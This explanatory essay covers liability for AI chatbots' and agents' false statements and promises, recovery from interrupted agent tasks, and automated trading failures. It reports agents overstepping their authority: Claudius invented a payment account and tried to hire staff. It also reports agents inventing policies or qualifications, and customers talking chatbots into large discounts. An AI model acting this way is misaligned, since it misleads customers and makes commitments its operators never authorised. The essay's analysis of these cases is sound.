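Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, the reduced prices for people travelling because of a death in the family. The Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) reproduces part of the chatbot's answer, according to which people who needed to travel at once "or have already travelled" could get the lower fare by submitting a form "within 90 days of the date your ticket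 was issued". The answer also linked to a page with the opposite rule, that Air Canada didn't accept requests after the trip.

Moffatt paid C$794.98 to fly out and C$845.38 to fly back. An employee had said on the phone that the bereavement fare would be about C$380 each way, but there was no evidence they had discussed applying for it later. Moffatt applied on 17 November and spent the winter exchanging emails with the airline. In February 2023, after Moffatt sent a screenshot of the chat, an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline would update it. Air Canada still didn't pay the difference, but offered a C$200 coupon, which Moffatt didn't accept.

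Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but didn't explain why. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, summarized this as a suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, a phrase many accounts of the case attribute to the airline. He called the argument "a remarkable submission" and wrote that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the company was responsible for everything on the site.

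Moffatt had no lawyer and hadn't named a legal ground for the claim. Rivers treated it as negligent misrepresentation, which means a careless false statement that causes a loss to someone who reasonably relies on it. He went through five elements:

| What the claimant must prove | Why Moffatt succeeded |
|---|---|
| The company owed a duty of care | Air Canada was selling a service and Moffatt was its customer |
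| The statement was untrue or misleading | The chatbot allowed claims after travel, but the airline's policy didn't |
| The company was careless | Air Canada hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and couldn't explain why customers should check one part of its site against another |
| The claimant reasonably relied on the statement | Moffatt had no reason to know that one part of the site was right and another wrong |
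| The reliance caused a loss | Moffatt would not have flown at short notice for the full fare |

The finding of carelessness has the weakest support. Rivers had no evidence about how Air Canada had built or tested the chatbot, so he more or less inferred it from the wrong answer. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) suggests that courts may be moving towards strict liability in practice, where a company is liable for its chatbot's false statements however careful it was.

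Rivers awarded C$650.88 in damages, and interest and fees brought the total to C$812.02. By his own breakdown of fares and taxes, the damages should have been C$670.88, but he made two C$10 addition errors, both in the airline's favour.

The decision carries little formal weight. Alexander Holburn's *Recent Aviation Decisions from the British Columbia Civil Resolution Tribunal* describes the tribunal as an online body for certain claims of up to C$5,000. The tribunal's rulings don't bind any court, and Rivers decided this case without an oral hearing. Air Canada relied on its tariff, the contract terms for its flights, but never filed the text, so nobody knows whether a well-drafted term would have protected it. The chat took place less than three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the chatbot may have followed a fixed script.

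Rivers compensated Moffatt for relying on a false statement rather than ordering Air Canada to keep a promise. The two remedies came to much the same amount in this case, but they can differ widely. Suppose the refund shop's agent promises the customer with the coffee grinder a €60 voucher for her trouble, though the shop never meant to offer one. If the promise is part of a contract, the shop owes her the voucher, but under negligent misrepresentation it owes her only what she lost by relying on the promise, which may be nothing.

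### When the promise itself binds

To get the voucher, she would have to show that the agent's words bound the shop. Lawyers distinguish between actual authority, which is what a company has allowed its representative to do, and apparent authority, which is what the company has led a reasonable customer to believe the representative may do. If a shop puts someone behind the till, customers can assume this person may sell things, even if the manager has secretly forbidden it.

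Anastasia Hinojosa argues in *The Bot Gave Away the Store* that this doctrine already covers chatbots. A company gives the chatbot its branding and an official customer service role, and customers can't see which promises the company has authorised. An AI system isn't a legal person, so some courts may prefer to treat its output as the company's own words, which often leads to the same result. UNCITRAL's *Model Law on Automated Contracting* also avoids the question of personhood. It is a template from the UN's trade law commission and has no force until a country enacts it. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, Article 7 attributes an automated system's action to whoever uses the system for that purpose, even if the outcome was unexpected. Attribution determines only whose act it was, and other rules determine whether the act created a contract.

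A dispute in June 2026 shows how much can depend on the choice between the two routes. Zack Giacomelli asked BMW Toronto whether it would buy back his 2021 X3. According to The Autopian's *BMW Dealership Honors Terrible Deal Made By Its AI Chatbot*, a representative called Quinn offered him C$27,162.79 by text message, replied that his counteroffer of C$28,000 "sounds reasonable", and suggested that he come in that afternoon. Moments later, a salesperson phoned to withdraw the offer and explained that Quinn was a chatbot. Canadian Auto Dealer's *It's okay to stub your toe* (2026) reports that the chatbot had confused his car loan balance with the purchase price. After the broadcaster CBC contacted the dealership, it reinstated the original offer, which was about C$7,000 more than it had wanted to pay.

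Giacomelli would have had little to claim for misrepresentation, because the dealership corrected the mistake before he had given anything up. A contract claim could have been worth the whole C$7,000, but he would have had to show that the messages amounted to a finished deal and that he had no reason to suspect an error. An offer that exactly matches the loan balance is slightly odd, but used-car prices vary a lot, and he couldn't see which numbers the chatbot had mixed up.

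### Obvious mistakes

Common-law courts generally won't let a customer hold a seller to a price that the customer knew was a mistake, and an absurd price is good evidence that they knew. (When two trading algorithms make a deal, it is harder to say who knew what.)

In February 2026 the owner of a small British business asked on Reddit for advice about a customer who had talked his website's chatbot into a discount. dev.ua reports that the chatbot was meant to help people navigate the site and to take orders and contact details. The customer got 25% off an order worth about £8,000, then kept negotiating until the chatbot offered 80%. According to Hinojosa, this took an hour. The checkout rejected the discount code, so the customer paid a deposit and typed the code into the comments. The owner cancelled the order and returned the deposit, and the customer threatened to sue.

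Only the owner's anonymous account is public. If it is accurate, the customer would probably lose, because someone who spends an hour pushing a chatbot to an 80% discount can hardly believe that the shop intended it, and the rejected code was a second warning. The owner's case would have been much harder if the customer had stopped at 25%, since shops often offer such discounts.

In January 2026, the Hangzhou Internet Court in China ruled more broadly that an AI has no legal capacity to express an intention, so its output can't be a binding offer. A man had asked an AI app about a university, and it invented a campus. When he objected, the app promised him 100,000 yuan (about $14,000) if it was wrong and advised him to sue in that court. He sued there for 9,999 yuan, City News Service reports. According to Ivy Liang of the law firm Gowling WLG, the court also refused to treat the promise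 as the provider's own intention, and the judgment is final.

That reasoning is too broad for a shop's refund agent. A vending machine can't express an intention either, but its owner still owes the customer a drink. The Hangzhou result is easier to defend on narrower grounds. The company offered a general-purpose app, paying for wrong answers was not part of its business, and it had never presented the app as a way to settle claims. A refund agent exists to settle claims, so customers have good reason to take its promises seriously.

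### Warnings and disclaimers

Many companies display a notice that their chatbot can make mistakes, but a German court ruling suggests this may not be enough. Verbraucherzentrale NRW, a consumer association, sued Aesthetify, a cosmetic treatment company whose managing directors are known as Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick. When asked whether the two were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, the company's chatbot answered yes and offered an appointment, although neither man has a specialist qualification.

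Aesthetify argued that the chatbot worked autonomously, that a contractor had built it using only correct texts, and that people know AI makes mistakes. The Higher Regional Court of Hamm rejected these arguments in May 2026. After the complaint, the company had easily stopped the false answers with a new instruction and a keyword filter, so it clearly had control over the chatbot. The judges also found that many consumers trust a computer's answer more than a person's. They added that the company would hardly have put a chatbot on its site if customers distrusted such answers.

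This case concerned misleading advertising, so the court ordered Aesthetify to stop the false claims but awarded patients no compensation. In June, CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026) listed the judgment as not final because the company could appeal to the Federal Court of Justice. The court did not decide what happens when a user provokes a false answer with leading questions, which is roughly what the British customer did.

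In England, a July 2026 statement by the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, which clarifies how existing law applies to new technology, gives warnings more weight. By Shoosmiths' summary, a company may be liable if it presents a chatbot as speaking on its behalf or implies that the chatbot's output is accurate, so it should tell users that the chatbot is an AI and may be wrong. The statement isn't law, though Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* notes that English judges have adopted the group's earlier statements. It is also less helpful on promises than on false statements of fact, because the consultation draft excluded contract formation, according to CMS's *UKJT consultation*.

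A general warning shouldn't release a company from its agent's plausible promise. The customer can't tell from the warning which answers to doubt, and she can't check them all without doing the agent's job herself. A specific limit is different because it lets her know what she can rely on. For example, the company might state next to the chat window that the agent can't offer vouchers and that a clerk confirms any extra payment by email.

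### A rule that didn't exist

An agent's false statement can cost people money even when it isn't a promise. In April 2025, programmers who used the coding assistant Cursor found that switching computers logged them out. One wrote to customer support and received an answer from "Sam", an AI. According to eWeek, Sam said that Cursor worked with one device per subscription "as a core security feature". No such policy existed. Cursor's maker, Anysphere, later attributed the answer to a hallucination, CX Network reports. By then some users had reportedly cancelled, according to the AI Incident Database's *Cursor AI support bot ("Sam")*.

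Apparent authority doesn't help these users, because Sam hadn't promised them anything. Negligent misrepresentation fits better. A programmer who bought a second subscription for a laptop could claim its price, provided the other elements were met. Someone who cancelled in annoyance would struggle to show a loss. So would the refund shop's customer if the agent invented a deadline and she gave up her claim, because she still has her right to the €140. But she doesn't know that, and she's unlikely to sue over a rule she believes is real.

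As of June 2026, DLA Piper had found no comparable US ruling on a chatbot's commercial statements. California's AB 316, however, prevents a company that developed, modified or used an AI system from escaping a civil claim by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The company can still dispute whether the harm was foreseeable, or argue that the claimant was partly to blame.

### What agents promise when left alone

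Experiments at Anthropic give a better idea of the kinds of promises agents make than disputes that reach courts or newspapers, though neither shows how often agents overpromise. In *Project Vend*, Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. The agent, called Claudius, chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers over Slack, the office messaging service.

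Claudius quoted prices for metal cubes without checking what they cost, and sold them at a loss. Customers talked it into giving them discount codes, and it then let other people use the codes to lower prices it had already quoted. For a time it told customers to pay into an account it had made up. It also said it would deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. After an employee questioned its discounts, it announced a plan to abolish them, but was offering them again within days. Its full history didn't fit in the model's context window, so it had to rely on notes, and Anthropic named memory as one of the main difficulties.

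The second phase, described in Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), used newer models and gave the agent a customer database. One of the most useful changes was requiring Claudius to look up the price and delivery time before answering a request for a new product. Its prices rose and its delivery estimates grew longer, but they were more realistic. A similar rule for the refund shop would require the agent to look up the payment schedule before it mentions Friday.

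Anthropic also added a second agent as a manager, which worked less well. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the manager approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, tripled refunds and doubled store credits. Anthropic observed that the two agents, which ran on the same model, had many of the same blind spots. They were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of 400 pounds of onions months ahead until an employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. Claudius also tried to hire a security guard for less than the minimum wage, though it had no authority to employ anyone.

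These customers were unusual because many were testing the agent for fun. The models are also old now, and the latest ones would probably make fewer of these mistakes. But a better grasp of prices wouldn't have prevented the onion contract, because the two agents had done some research on onion prices and still missed that the deal was illegal.

In December 2025, Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) gave 69 employees an agent each to buy and sell their belongings. The agents negotiated without asking anyone's approval and struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees then met to exchange the goods. One man's agent bought him the same snowboard he already owned. The deals were much easier to carry out than they would be among strangers, because everyone had agreed in advance to honour them and the agents had put each one in writing.

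Anthropic also ran versions of the market in which a weaker model represented some people. In one case, the same buyer paid $38 for a broken bicycle when the weaker model was selling it and $65 when the stronger one was. Participants rated their deals about equally fair whichever model had represented them. People bound by an agent's deal may therefore not know that it was a bad one.

### A task cut off in the middle

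An agent can also fail by stopping halfway through a promise. Suppose a customer asks a travel company's agent to book a flight to Lisbon for €180 and a hotel for three nights. The agent books the flight, and then its server crashes. When the agent restarts, it has only the original request, so it books the flight again before booking the hotel, and the customer pays €360 for two seats on the same plane.

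The basic remedy is a durable log, a record kept on storage that survives a crash. The software around the agent logs each step before starting it and logs the result afterwards. On restart, it reads the log, finds that the flight is booked and continues with the hotel.

But the crash may come after the airline has made the booking and before its confirmation reaches the log. The log then shows the agent's request but no result, and only the airline knows whether the flight was booked. If the agent repeats the request, the customer may get two flights, and if it doesn't, she may get none.

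Engineers prevent duplicate bookings with an idempotency key, a unique label attached to a request so that repeating it has no further effect. Before the first attempt, the software creates a key, say "trip-4821-flight", and saves it in the log. The airline stores the key with the booking. If a second request arrives with the same key, the airline returns the original booking reference and does not charge again.

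| Last entry in the log | What may have happened | What to do after the restart |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the flight | No request has gone out | Book the flight |
| Flight requested, no result | The airline may or may not have booked it | Repeat the request with the same key |
| Flight booked | The customer has a flight but no hotel | Book the hotel |
| Hotel full | The customer has a flight she may not want | Ask her, or cancel the flight |

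An ordinary program that restarts will normally repeat the same request, but a language model may reconsider and choose the 9:40 flight instead of the 8:15. If it also makes up a new key, the airline cannot recognise the repetition. Ordinary software should therefore create the keys, and the log must contain the exact flight the agent chose. Keys also work only if the other company supports them, and many services delete them after a while. Without a valid key, the agent has to search the airline's records for an existing booking before it tries again, and if the result is unclear, it should pass the case to a person.

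The last row of the table calls for a compensating action, a new step that offsets an earlier one. Cancelling the flight might return €140 of the €180. That doesn't fully undo the booking, because the customer has lost €40 and the seat may be gone if she changes her mind. Similarly, the agent can correct an email to her employer about the trip but can't unsend it. Changing the order of the steps often helps. If the agent reserves a hotel with free cancellation before buying the flight, the customer loses no money if the process fails between the two steps.

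The refund shop needs the same protection, because without a key, a restarted agent might send the customer €140 twice. It is worse for her if the software records the refund as paid before the payment system has confirmed it and the payment then fails, because every clerk who looks at her case will think she already has her money.

### Keeping promises outside the agent

A log of steps covers only tasks that have begun. A promise to pay by Friday may require no step until Friday. By then the conversation has ended, and the agent may be down or the shop may have switched to another model. If the promise is recorded only in the chat, the shop will keep it only by chance.

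Saving the transcript helps, but a clerk would have to read perhaps 40 messages to find one sentence, and a new model might interpret it differently. The shop needs a separate list of promises. Each entry should contain the agent's exact words, what the shop owes and to whom, the deadline and any conditions, the rule that allowed the promise, and the person responsible for it. During an outage, clerks can then start with the promises due that day.

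The agent should record a promised payment in the shop's system first, and tell the customer about it only after the system returns a reference number. If the agent makes the promise first and then crashes, the customer is counting on money that the shop knows nothing about. If it crashes after recording the payment but before telling her, the worst outcome is that the shop pays her without warning.

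The customer should get a copy of what the agent told her, with the reference number. Moffatt could prove what Air Canada's chatbot had written because of a screenshot, but most people don't take one. Someone who phones a voice agent has no record of the call unless the company sends a confirmation.

The list also helps when a promise turns out to be wrong. BMW Toronto caught Quinn's offer within minutes, while Air Canada acknowledged its chatbot's error almost three months after Moffatt had relied on it. Correcting a false promise sooner reduces what people lose by believing it. A searchable record of the chatbot's answers would also have let Air Canada look for other bereaved passengers who had received the same advice.

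### Exploitation and limits on authority

Companies object that if they must stand by whatever an agent promises, people will set out to trick it. The British discount and the Anthropic shop show that some will. To the related objection that liability will slow adoption of the technology, Hinojosa replies that the law already holds companies responsible for junior employees and automated checkouts. That is mostly right, but an agent is more exposed than a junior employee. A trick that works on an agent can spread online overnight and thousands of people can use it before a manager notices, whereas a customer who tricks one sales assistant can do so only in that shop.

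Companies can limit how much an agent gives away. Suppose a shop lets its refund agent offer each customer at most €25 in goodwill payments. If 1% of its 50,000 monthly conversations end in an undeserved €25 payment, the shop loses €12,500 a month. If a trick for getting the payment spreads and the share rises to 20%, it loses €250,000. The shop therefore also needs a daily limit on total payments, perhaps €1,000, after which a clerk must approve each further payment.

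The payment system has to enforce the limit. Anthropic's manager agent had a rule against pricing below a 50% margin and approved most exceptions anyway, whereas a payment system that rejects anything above €25 makes no exceptions. But such a limit blocks only the payment, not the agent's offer. When the British shop's checkout refused the 80% code, the owner still had an angry customer with a written offer. A secret limit also doesn't defeat apparent authority, which depends on what the customer could see. The shop has to tell customers about the limit and check the agent's replies for offers above it.

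Businesses that deal with each other through agents can agree on such limits in advance. The European Law Institute's *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*, a joint project with UNCITRAL, is meant to give them standard wording. Consumers can rarely negotiate terms, so they depend on what the company displays and on the general law.

Visible limits and the rule on known mistakes still protect companies that are held to plausible promises. The company should have to prove that the customer knew about the mistake, rather than honest customers having to prove that they didn't. It has the full record of the chat, where evidence such as an hour of haggling will be easy to find.

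Companies may overcorrect. According to Dmitry Yakin's *A BMW dealer let an AI run negotiations*, BMW Toronto has since said that only its staff will give final prices. This is sensible for used cars, where each deal is large and someone has to inspect the vehicle anyway. At a refund desk, the same policy would make every customer wait for a clerk, even when the order database shows that the shop owes them money. The shop could instead let its agent promise any refund of up to €200 that the database confirms is owed, and have it give a date for a clerk's decision on any other request.

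## Trading algorithms that stop or misprice

If a shop's agent offers an absurd price, a court can ask whether the customer realised it was a mistake. When software makes the deal for both sides, there may be no person who sees the price until afterwards. Financial markets faced this problem long before shops did, and they also had to deal with automated traders that stop trading when others depend on them. The leading court ruling is the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), which concerns a series of failures that began with a password change.

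### Quoine v B2C2

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore and was also its main market maker. A market maker continuously offers to buy and sell, so that others can trade when they want to, and earns the difference between the two prices. Quoine made about 98% of the exchange's market-making trades, using a program that took its prices from other exchanges. On 13 April 2017 the company changed some passwords and forgot to update the program, which then stopped placing new orders to trade Ether for bitcoin. The program's error alert was switched off, so no warning appeared while the exchange's list of open orders shrank over the next six days.

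The exchange used that list to check whether customers who traded with borrowed money could still repay their loans. On 19 April, when few sensible orders were left, it wrongly treated two customers, Pulsar Trading Capital and Yu Tomita, as unable to repay. It automatically bought Ether on their behalf at the best available price to repay their loans.

By then the best price came from B2C2, another market maker. B2C2's software needed a starting price for its calculations even when the list of orders was empty, so its director, Maxime Boonen, had set a fallback of 10 bitcoin per Ether. The market rate was about 0.04. In 13 trades, B2C2 sold about 309 Ether for 3,092 bitcoin, instead of the roughly 12 it would have received at the market rate. Pulsar owed about 3,000 of those bitcoin but owned only 13.5, and the exchange had no check for that.

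At 6:15 the next morning, Boonen emailed Quoine with the subject line "Major Quoine database breakdown, please call us urgently". Quoine cancelled the trades that day and returned the coins to their previous owners, and B2C2 sued.

Quoine's terms described a filled order as "irreversible". The company pointed to a risk statement, posted on its website a month before the trades, which allowed it to cancel trades made at an "aberrant value". The judges held that Quoine couldn't change the contract by uploading a page without telling its users. The clause wouldn't have helped anyway, because it covered prices that the exchange's system had miscalculated, and B2C2's software had placed its orders at exactly the price Boonen set. Quoine had therefore broken its contract, unless the trades were invalid.

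### What the programmer knew

Quoine argued that the contracts were invalid because of unilateral mistake, where only one side is mistaken. Singapore law has two versions of this defence. At common law, a contract is void if one side was mistaken about a basic term, such as the price, and the other side actually knew of the mistake. In equity, a more flexible body of rules, a court can set the contract aside if the other side knew or should have known of the mistake and behaved unconscionably.

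Both versions depend on what someone knew when the contract was made, but around midnight on 19 April no human knew that there was a contract. B2C2's program was deterministic, which means that the same input always produced the same output. The court therefore traced the price to a decision that Boonen had made earlier, and considered his state of mind. The judges asked whether he had known, or should have known, that only someone making a mistake would ever accept his price, and whether he had set it to profit from such a mistake.

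Critics of the trial judgment objected that no programmer can know about a mistake that hasn't happened yet. The majority replied that the programmer need only have had that type of mistake in mind. It also took into account anything the programmer learned up to the moment of the contract. B2C2 would therefore have risked losing if Boonen had learned on 18 April that the exchange was failing and had left his program running to profit from it.

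The evidence favoured Boonen. He had lowered the fallback price twice, from a very high number to 50 bitcoin and then to 10. The trial judge accepted that his main aims were to keep the software running and to protect B2C2 against unexpected events. Boonen had thought trades at that price unlikely, and he didn't know about Quoine's fault until after the trades. The majority also doubted that Pulsar had made the right kind of mistake. Pulsar's order was to buy at the best available price, and it got that price. It wrongly believed that the exchange would work properly, but that was not a term of the deal.

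Jonathan Mance, the only dissenter among the five judges, would have allowed Quoine to undo the trades. He objected that the majority's test requires the programmer to have either foreseen the particular breakdown or believed that every trade at his price would be a mistake. Mance, who called computers "outworkers, not overlords", argued that people who see a strange price normally check the market to decide whether it is an error, and that the test leaves out this step only because computers made the deal.

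Mance proposed asking what any reasonable trader who knew the circumstances of the trades would have thought, and Boonen's email provided the answer. Mance gave little weight to Quoine's carelessness, because the same thing could have happened if a digger had cut a cable. He preferred a remedy in equity so that a court could refuse it when an innocent third party had already bought the coins. B2C2's software had sold almost a third of the bitcoin on nine other exchanges before the reversal, but nobody argued that the trades should stand for that reason.

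Mance's result is fairer, since B2C2 stood to gain perhaps millions of dollars from a fault it recognised at once. But the resales show why the majority cared about certainty, because a trader who has resold the coins needs to know whether the original purchase will stand. The answer to Mance's question is obvious at 250 times the market rate, but not at three times. An exchange can settle this in advance by publishing a price threshold in its rules, which a court can't easily do.

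### Agents whose actions nobody wrote

The majority's test requires a person who decided what the program would do. Suppose a shop's pricing agent lists a €140 coffee grinder at €1.40, and a reseller's buying agent orders 500 of them. The reseller's staff wrote only "buy stock that we can resell at a profit". The provider trained the model but has never heard of the shop. Nobody on the reseller's side considered whether the €1.40 price might be a mistake, so on a literal reading of the test the reseller keeps the grinders. The test therefore gives buyers a perverse incentive to keep their agents' instructions vague.

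A model may also respond differently to the same input, ordering the grinders on one run and querying the price on the next. Asking why someone programmed it to place the order may therefore not help a court. The majority confined its ruling to deterministic programs. The trial judge had expected the law to develop, particularly for computers that could be said to have "a mind of [their] own".

A court could still use parts of the existing test. If the reseller had told its agent to look for pricing errors, the reseller would clearly have planned to exploit them. If an employee saw the order on a screen and let it go ahead, the employee's knowledge would count, because the majority also counted the knowledge of the person running the program.

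The agent's own log is a harder case. Suppose it contains the line "price probably missing two zeros". No human at the reseller read it before the purchase, so it isn't clear that the reseller knew about the error. If courts treated the log as the reseller's knowledge, companies would have a reason to stop keeping logs, which they need to find wrong decisions and broken promises.

Mance's question avoids most of these problems, because a court can ask what a reasonable reseller would have thought of a €1.40 grinder without examining anyone's mind or any model's log. It is the better test for agents of this kind. The certainty argument against it is also weaker here than in a fast market, because the shop can usually cancel before the grinders leave the warehouse.

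### General laws on automated contracts

UNCITRAL's model law treats an automated system's action as its user's, even when the outcome was unexpected. That rule alone would bind the shop to its €1.40 price. But under Article 8, broadly speaking, the other party cannot rely on an action that the system's user could not reasonably have expected if the other party knew this or should have known.

This is closer to Mance's approach than to the majority's, because what the reseller should have known doesn't depend on its programmer's intentions. The parties could still argue about when the reseller should have known, if its staff saw the order only the next day. The UN Information Service (2024) announced that the model law covers AI and deals between machines. The law is meant to supplement UNCITRAL's older texts on electronic commerce, which over 100 jurisdictions have enacted. The UN General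 Assembly adopted a resolution on the model law in December 2024.

In the United States, 49 states have adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model statute from 1999. It recognises contracts between two "electronic agents" even if no person reviewed what they did. Its rule on errors protects individuals who deal with someone else's system. If a customer types 11 grinders instead of one and the shop's system gives her no chance to notice or correct the mistake, she can cancel the purchase. To do so, she must tell the shop promptly, follow its reasonable instructions for returning the goods, and not have used them. The shop's terms can't remove this right.

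The rule wouldn't have helped Quoine, because it protects individuals and the dispute was between companies. It doesn't protect the shop from its own agent's errors either. The rule covers an error "made by the individual", so it's doubtful whether a customer can use it when her own shopping agent orders 11 grinders, a gap that matters more now than in 1999. If she can't, she would have to rely on the ordinary law of mistake, which the statute leaves in place.

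A confirmation page satisfies the rule if a person reads it. When a shopping agent clicks through the page in a fraction of a second, the customer has no real chance to correct the error, even though the shop offered one. For large or unusual orders, a message sent directly to the customer would be a better check.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

Stock markets had a much larger failure of this kind seven years before Quoine's. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share indices that had already lost about 4% that day fell another 5% to 6% within minutes, then rebounded almost as quickly. *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* presents the findings of two US regulators, the CFTC for futures and the SEC for shares.

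They traced the fall to an already unsettled market and a single large order. A fund manager used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program set its pace by trading volume, regardless of price. High-speed traders bought some of the contracts and quickly resold them to each other. This raised the volume, so the program sold faster.

As prices plunged, many firms' automated systems for trading individual shares paused. Pausing was sensible for each firm, because the prices might have come from faulty data and the possible losses were growing. But the combined pauses left some shares with hardly any real buyers, much as Waymo's cautious cars together blocked streets.

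Market makers had to quote both buying and selling prices at all times. Those that didn't want to trade could comply by entering stub quotes, placeholders such as an offer to buy at one cent or to sell at $100,000. Normally nobody traded at these prices. On 6 May, customers' orders to sell at the best available price used up all the real offers and reached the placeholders, and some shares that had been worth tens of dollars sold for a cent. B2C2's software later used a similar placeholder, a fallback price of 10 bitcoin, which also led to trades far from the market price.

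The market makers who posted stub quotes met the letter of their availability duty all afternoon without providing the service. A refund agent that answers every message within ten seconds with "we're looking into it" also meets a response-time target. The SEC (2010) approved a ban on stub quotes that took effect that December. It required market makers to quote prices within a set distance of the best ones in the national market, but not to quote more often. For the most heavily traded shares, the limit was 8% for most of the day and 20% near the opening and the close. For shares without a circuit breaker (an automatic pause after a sharp price move), it was 30%. If the best offer to buy a heavily traded share was $40 at midday, a market maker's own offer had to be at least $36.80, though it could drift another 1.5% from the market before the firm had to replace it.

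### From cancelling trades to preventing them

After the crash, the exchanges cancelled trades at prices more than 60% away from those before the disruption. They chose this threshold in a process that market participants couldn't follow. For a share that had traded at $40, they cancelled sales below $16. Someone who had sold at $15 got the shares back, but someone who had sold at $17 lost $23 a share.

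Cancelling trades also hurt people who had done nothing wrong. Suppose a trader bought shares at $15 and resold them at $38 a few minutes later. If the exchange cancels the purchase but not the resale, she has to buy the shares again at the recovered price to deliver them. If she had known the cutoff for cancelling trades in advance, she could have waited before reselling.

In September 2010 the SEC (2010) approved fixed thresholds:

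| Situation | Exchange cancels trades at least this far away |
|---|---|
| Circuit breaker applies, share costs up to $25 | 10% from the price that triggered the pause |
| Circuit breaker applies, share costs over $25 and up to $50 | 5% from the trigger price |
| Circuit breaker applies, share costs over $50 | 3% from the trigger price |
| No circuit breaker, 5 to 20 shares affected | 10% from the reference price, usually the last before the disruption |
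| No circuit breaker, more than 20 shares affected | 30% from the reference price |

The circuit breaker paused trading in a share for five minutes if its price moved 10% within five minutes. For the $40 share, a fall to $36 would trigger it, and the exchange would cancel any sales at $34.20 or less. Everyone could calculate both prices before trading. When more than 20 shares were affected and there was no circuit breaker, the wider limit left other traders with fewer cancelled trades to sort out.

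To prevent bad trades, the exchanges proposed a system of price bands in 2011 called limit up-limit down, which blocks trades outside a range around recent prices. If a share stays at the edge of its range for 15 seconds during the day, its main exchange must pause trading.

Once the price bands were in place, exchanges had less reason to cancel trades. The Texas Stock Exchange's *Clearly Erroneous Execution Rules* (2026), which are aligned with those of other US exchanges, let trades within the bands stand during regular hours, with narrow exceptions. The exchange can still review a trade if, for example, the bands weren't available or its own systems let through a trade outside them. Users can therefore usually rely on a completed trade, and the exchange can still remedy its own faults. Quoine promised that trades were final, but it had no price bands to make that promise safe.

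US exchanges planned to start overnight trading late on 6 December 2026, mostly for overseas investors, according to ABC News' *US stock markets to launch overnight trading late Sunday* (2026). Fewer people trade at night, so a single order can move a price further. The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) therefore extends the price bands to the hours between 9 p.m. and 4 a.m. The lower limit is 20% below the official closing price or the last standard-sized trade as of 7:45 p.m., whichever is lower. The upper limit is 20% above whichever is higher. If a share closed at $40 and last traded at $42, it can trade overnight between $32 and $50.40.

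When a share hits an overnight limit, trading continues unless the share's main exchange decides to halt it. A halt lasts for the rest of the night, and the SEC expects more buyers and sellers to be present when trading resumes. The exchanges will collect data on this first phase before proposing permanent rules.

### Europe's duty to keep quoting

Price bands limit bad prices but don't give anyone a reason to stay in the market. The EU's main law on financial markets, MiFID II, has addressed this since January 2018. An investment firm that uses algorithms to make markets must sign an agreement with the trading venue and quote for at least half of each day's continuous trading, a minimum set by a 2017 regulation. The firm must offer to buy and sell at the same time, in comparable amounts and at competitive prices, so a stub quote wouldn't count.

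The regulation also requires a firm to sign if it has already been quoting in this way for at least half the trading hours on half the trading days in a month. The duty therefore applies to firms whose presence others have probably come to rely on, whether or not those firms ever promised to stay.

A firm may stop quoting in exceptional circumstances. These include extreme volatility across most of the venue's instruments, war, strikes, cyberattacks, and disorderly trading caused by, for example, a flood of erroneous orders. They also include problems that prevent the firm from managing its own risks, such as a broken data feed. The venue has to announce the market-wide events and say when normal trading resumes.

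In reliability engineering terms, this is a 50% availability objective with generous exclusions. The duty may therefore be weakest on the days when people most need it. On a trading day of eight and a half hours, a firm could quote for the calmest four and a quarter hours and stop for the rest. Quoine's failure would probably have been excluded as a data feed problem, at least until someone noticed it.

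One reason for this leniency is that a market maker that has to quote without reliable data may lose heavily within minutes, and wrong prices can mislead everyone else. Stricter duties could also lead firms to leave the business. For many liquid instruments, the EU partly compensates by requiring venues to reward firms that keep quoting in stressed markets.

The EU also regulates how automated traders stop. A firm must have a kill function that lets it immediately cancel any or all of its unfilled orders on every venue where it trades. Venues must have one too, partly to cancel orders for firms that can no longer do so themselves. The firm's continuity plans must cover the loss of systems, staff, data and outside suppliers, and the firm must test them every year. The plans must also cover how to manage outstanding orders and positions after a shutdown, and the shutdown must not disrupt the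 market.

Since January 2025, the firms' continuity plans have also had to meet the EU's digital resilience rules for finance. A 2024 revision of MiFID II requires venues to publish information about the circumstances in which they halt or restrict trading.

### What consumer agents can borrow

The ban on stub quotes applies almost directly to AI agents. A refund agent that can't reach the order database may still produce a plausible answer, such as "refunds take 14 days", because its model was trained on many returns policies. Like B2C2's fallback price, that answer keeps the system running and looks real to the person who receives it. The agent should instead say that it can't see the order, and it should not give a date.

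Price bands also have an equivalent in the refund shop. Markets measure pricing errors against the national best price, and the shop can measure refund errors against the amount the customer paid. For her grinder, the published limit on what the agent can pay would be €140. A customer who then receives €140 can rely on it, and the shop gives up the right to reverse the refund later.

A market maker's kill function cancels offers nobody has accepted, but completed trades stand. A kill function for the shop's agent should likewise stop new offers and withdraw open ones, as well as switch off the chat window. Refunds the agent has already promised should stay in the payment queue. Cancelling is easier on an exchange, where an order disappears from everyone's screen at once. A customer who left the chat with an offer of a €60 voucher won't know the shop has withdrawn it unless someone writes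 to her.

The 50% duty is a poor model for a refund desk. A trader can usually go to another market maker and accept a slightly worse price, but a customer can only claim a refund from the shop that owes it. If the shop's agent were available half the time and she had no other way to claim, she could lose her refund because her deadline fell while the agent was unavailable. The shop should keep accepting claims even when a broken data feed gives the agent good reason to stop deciding them.

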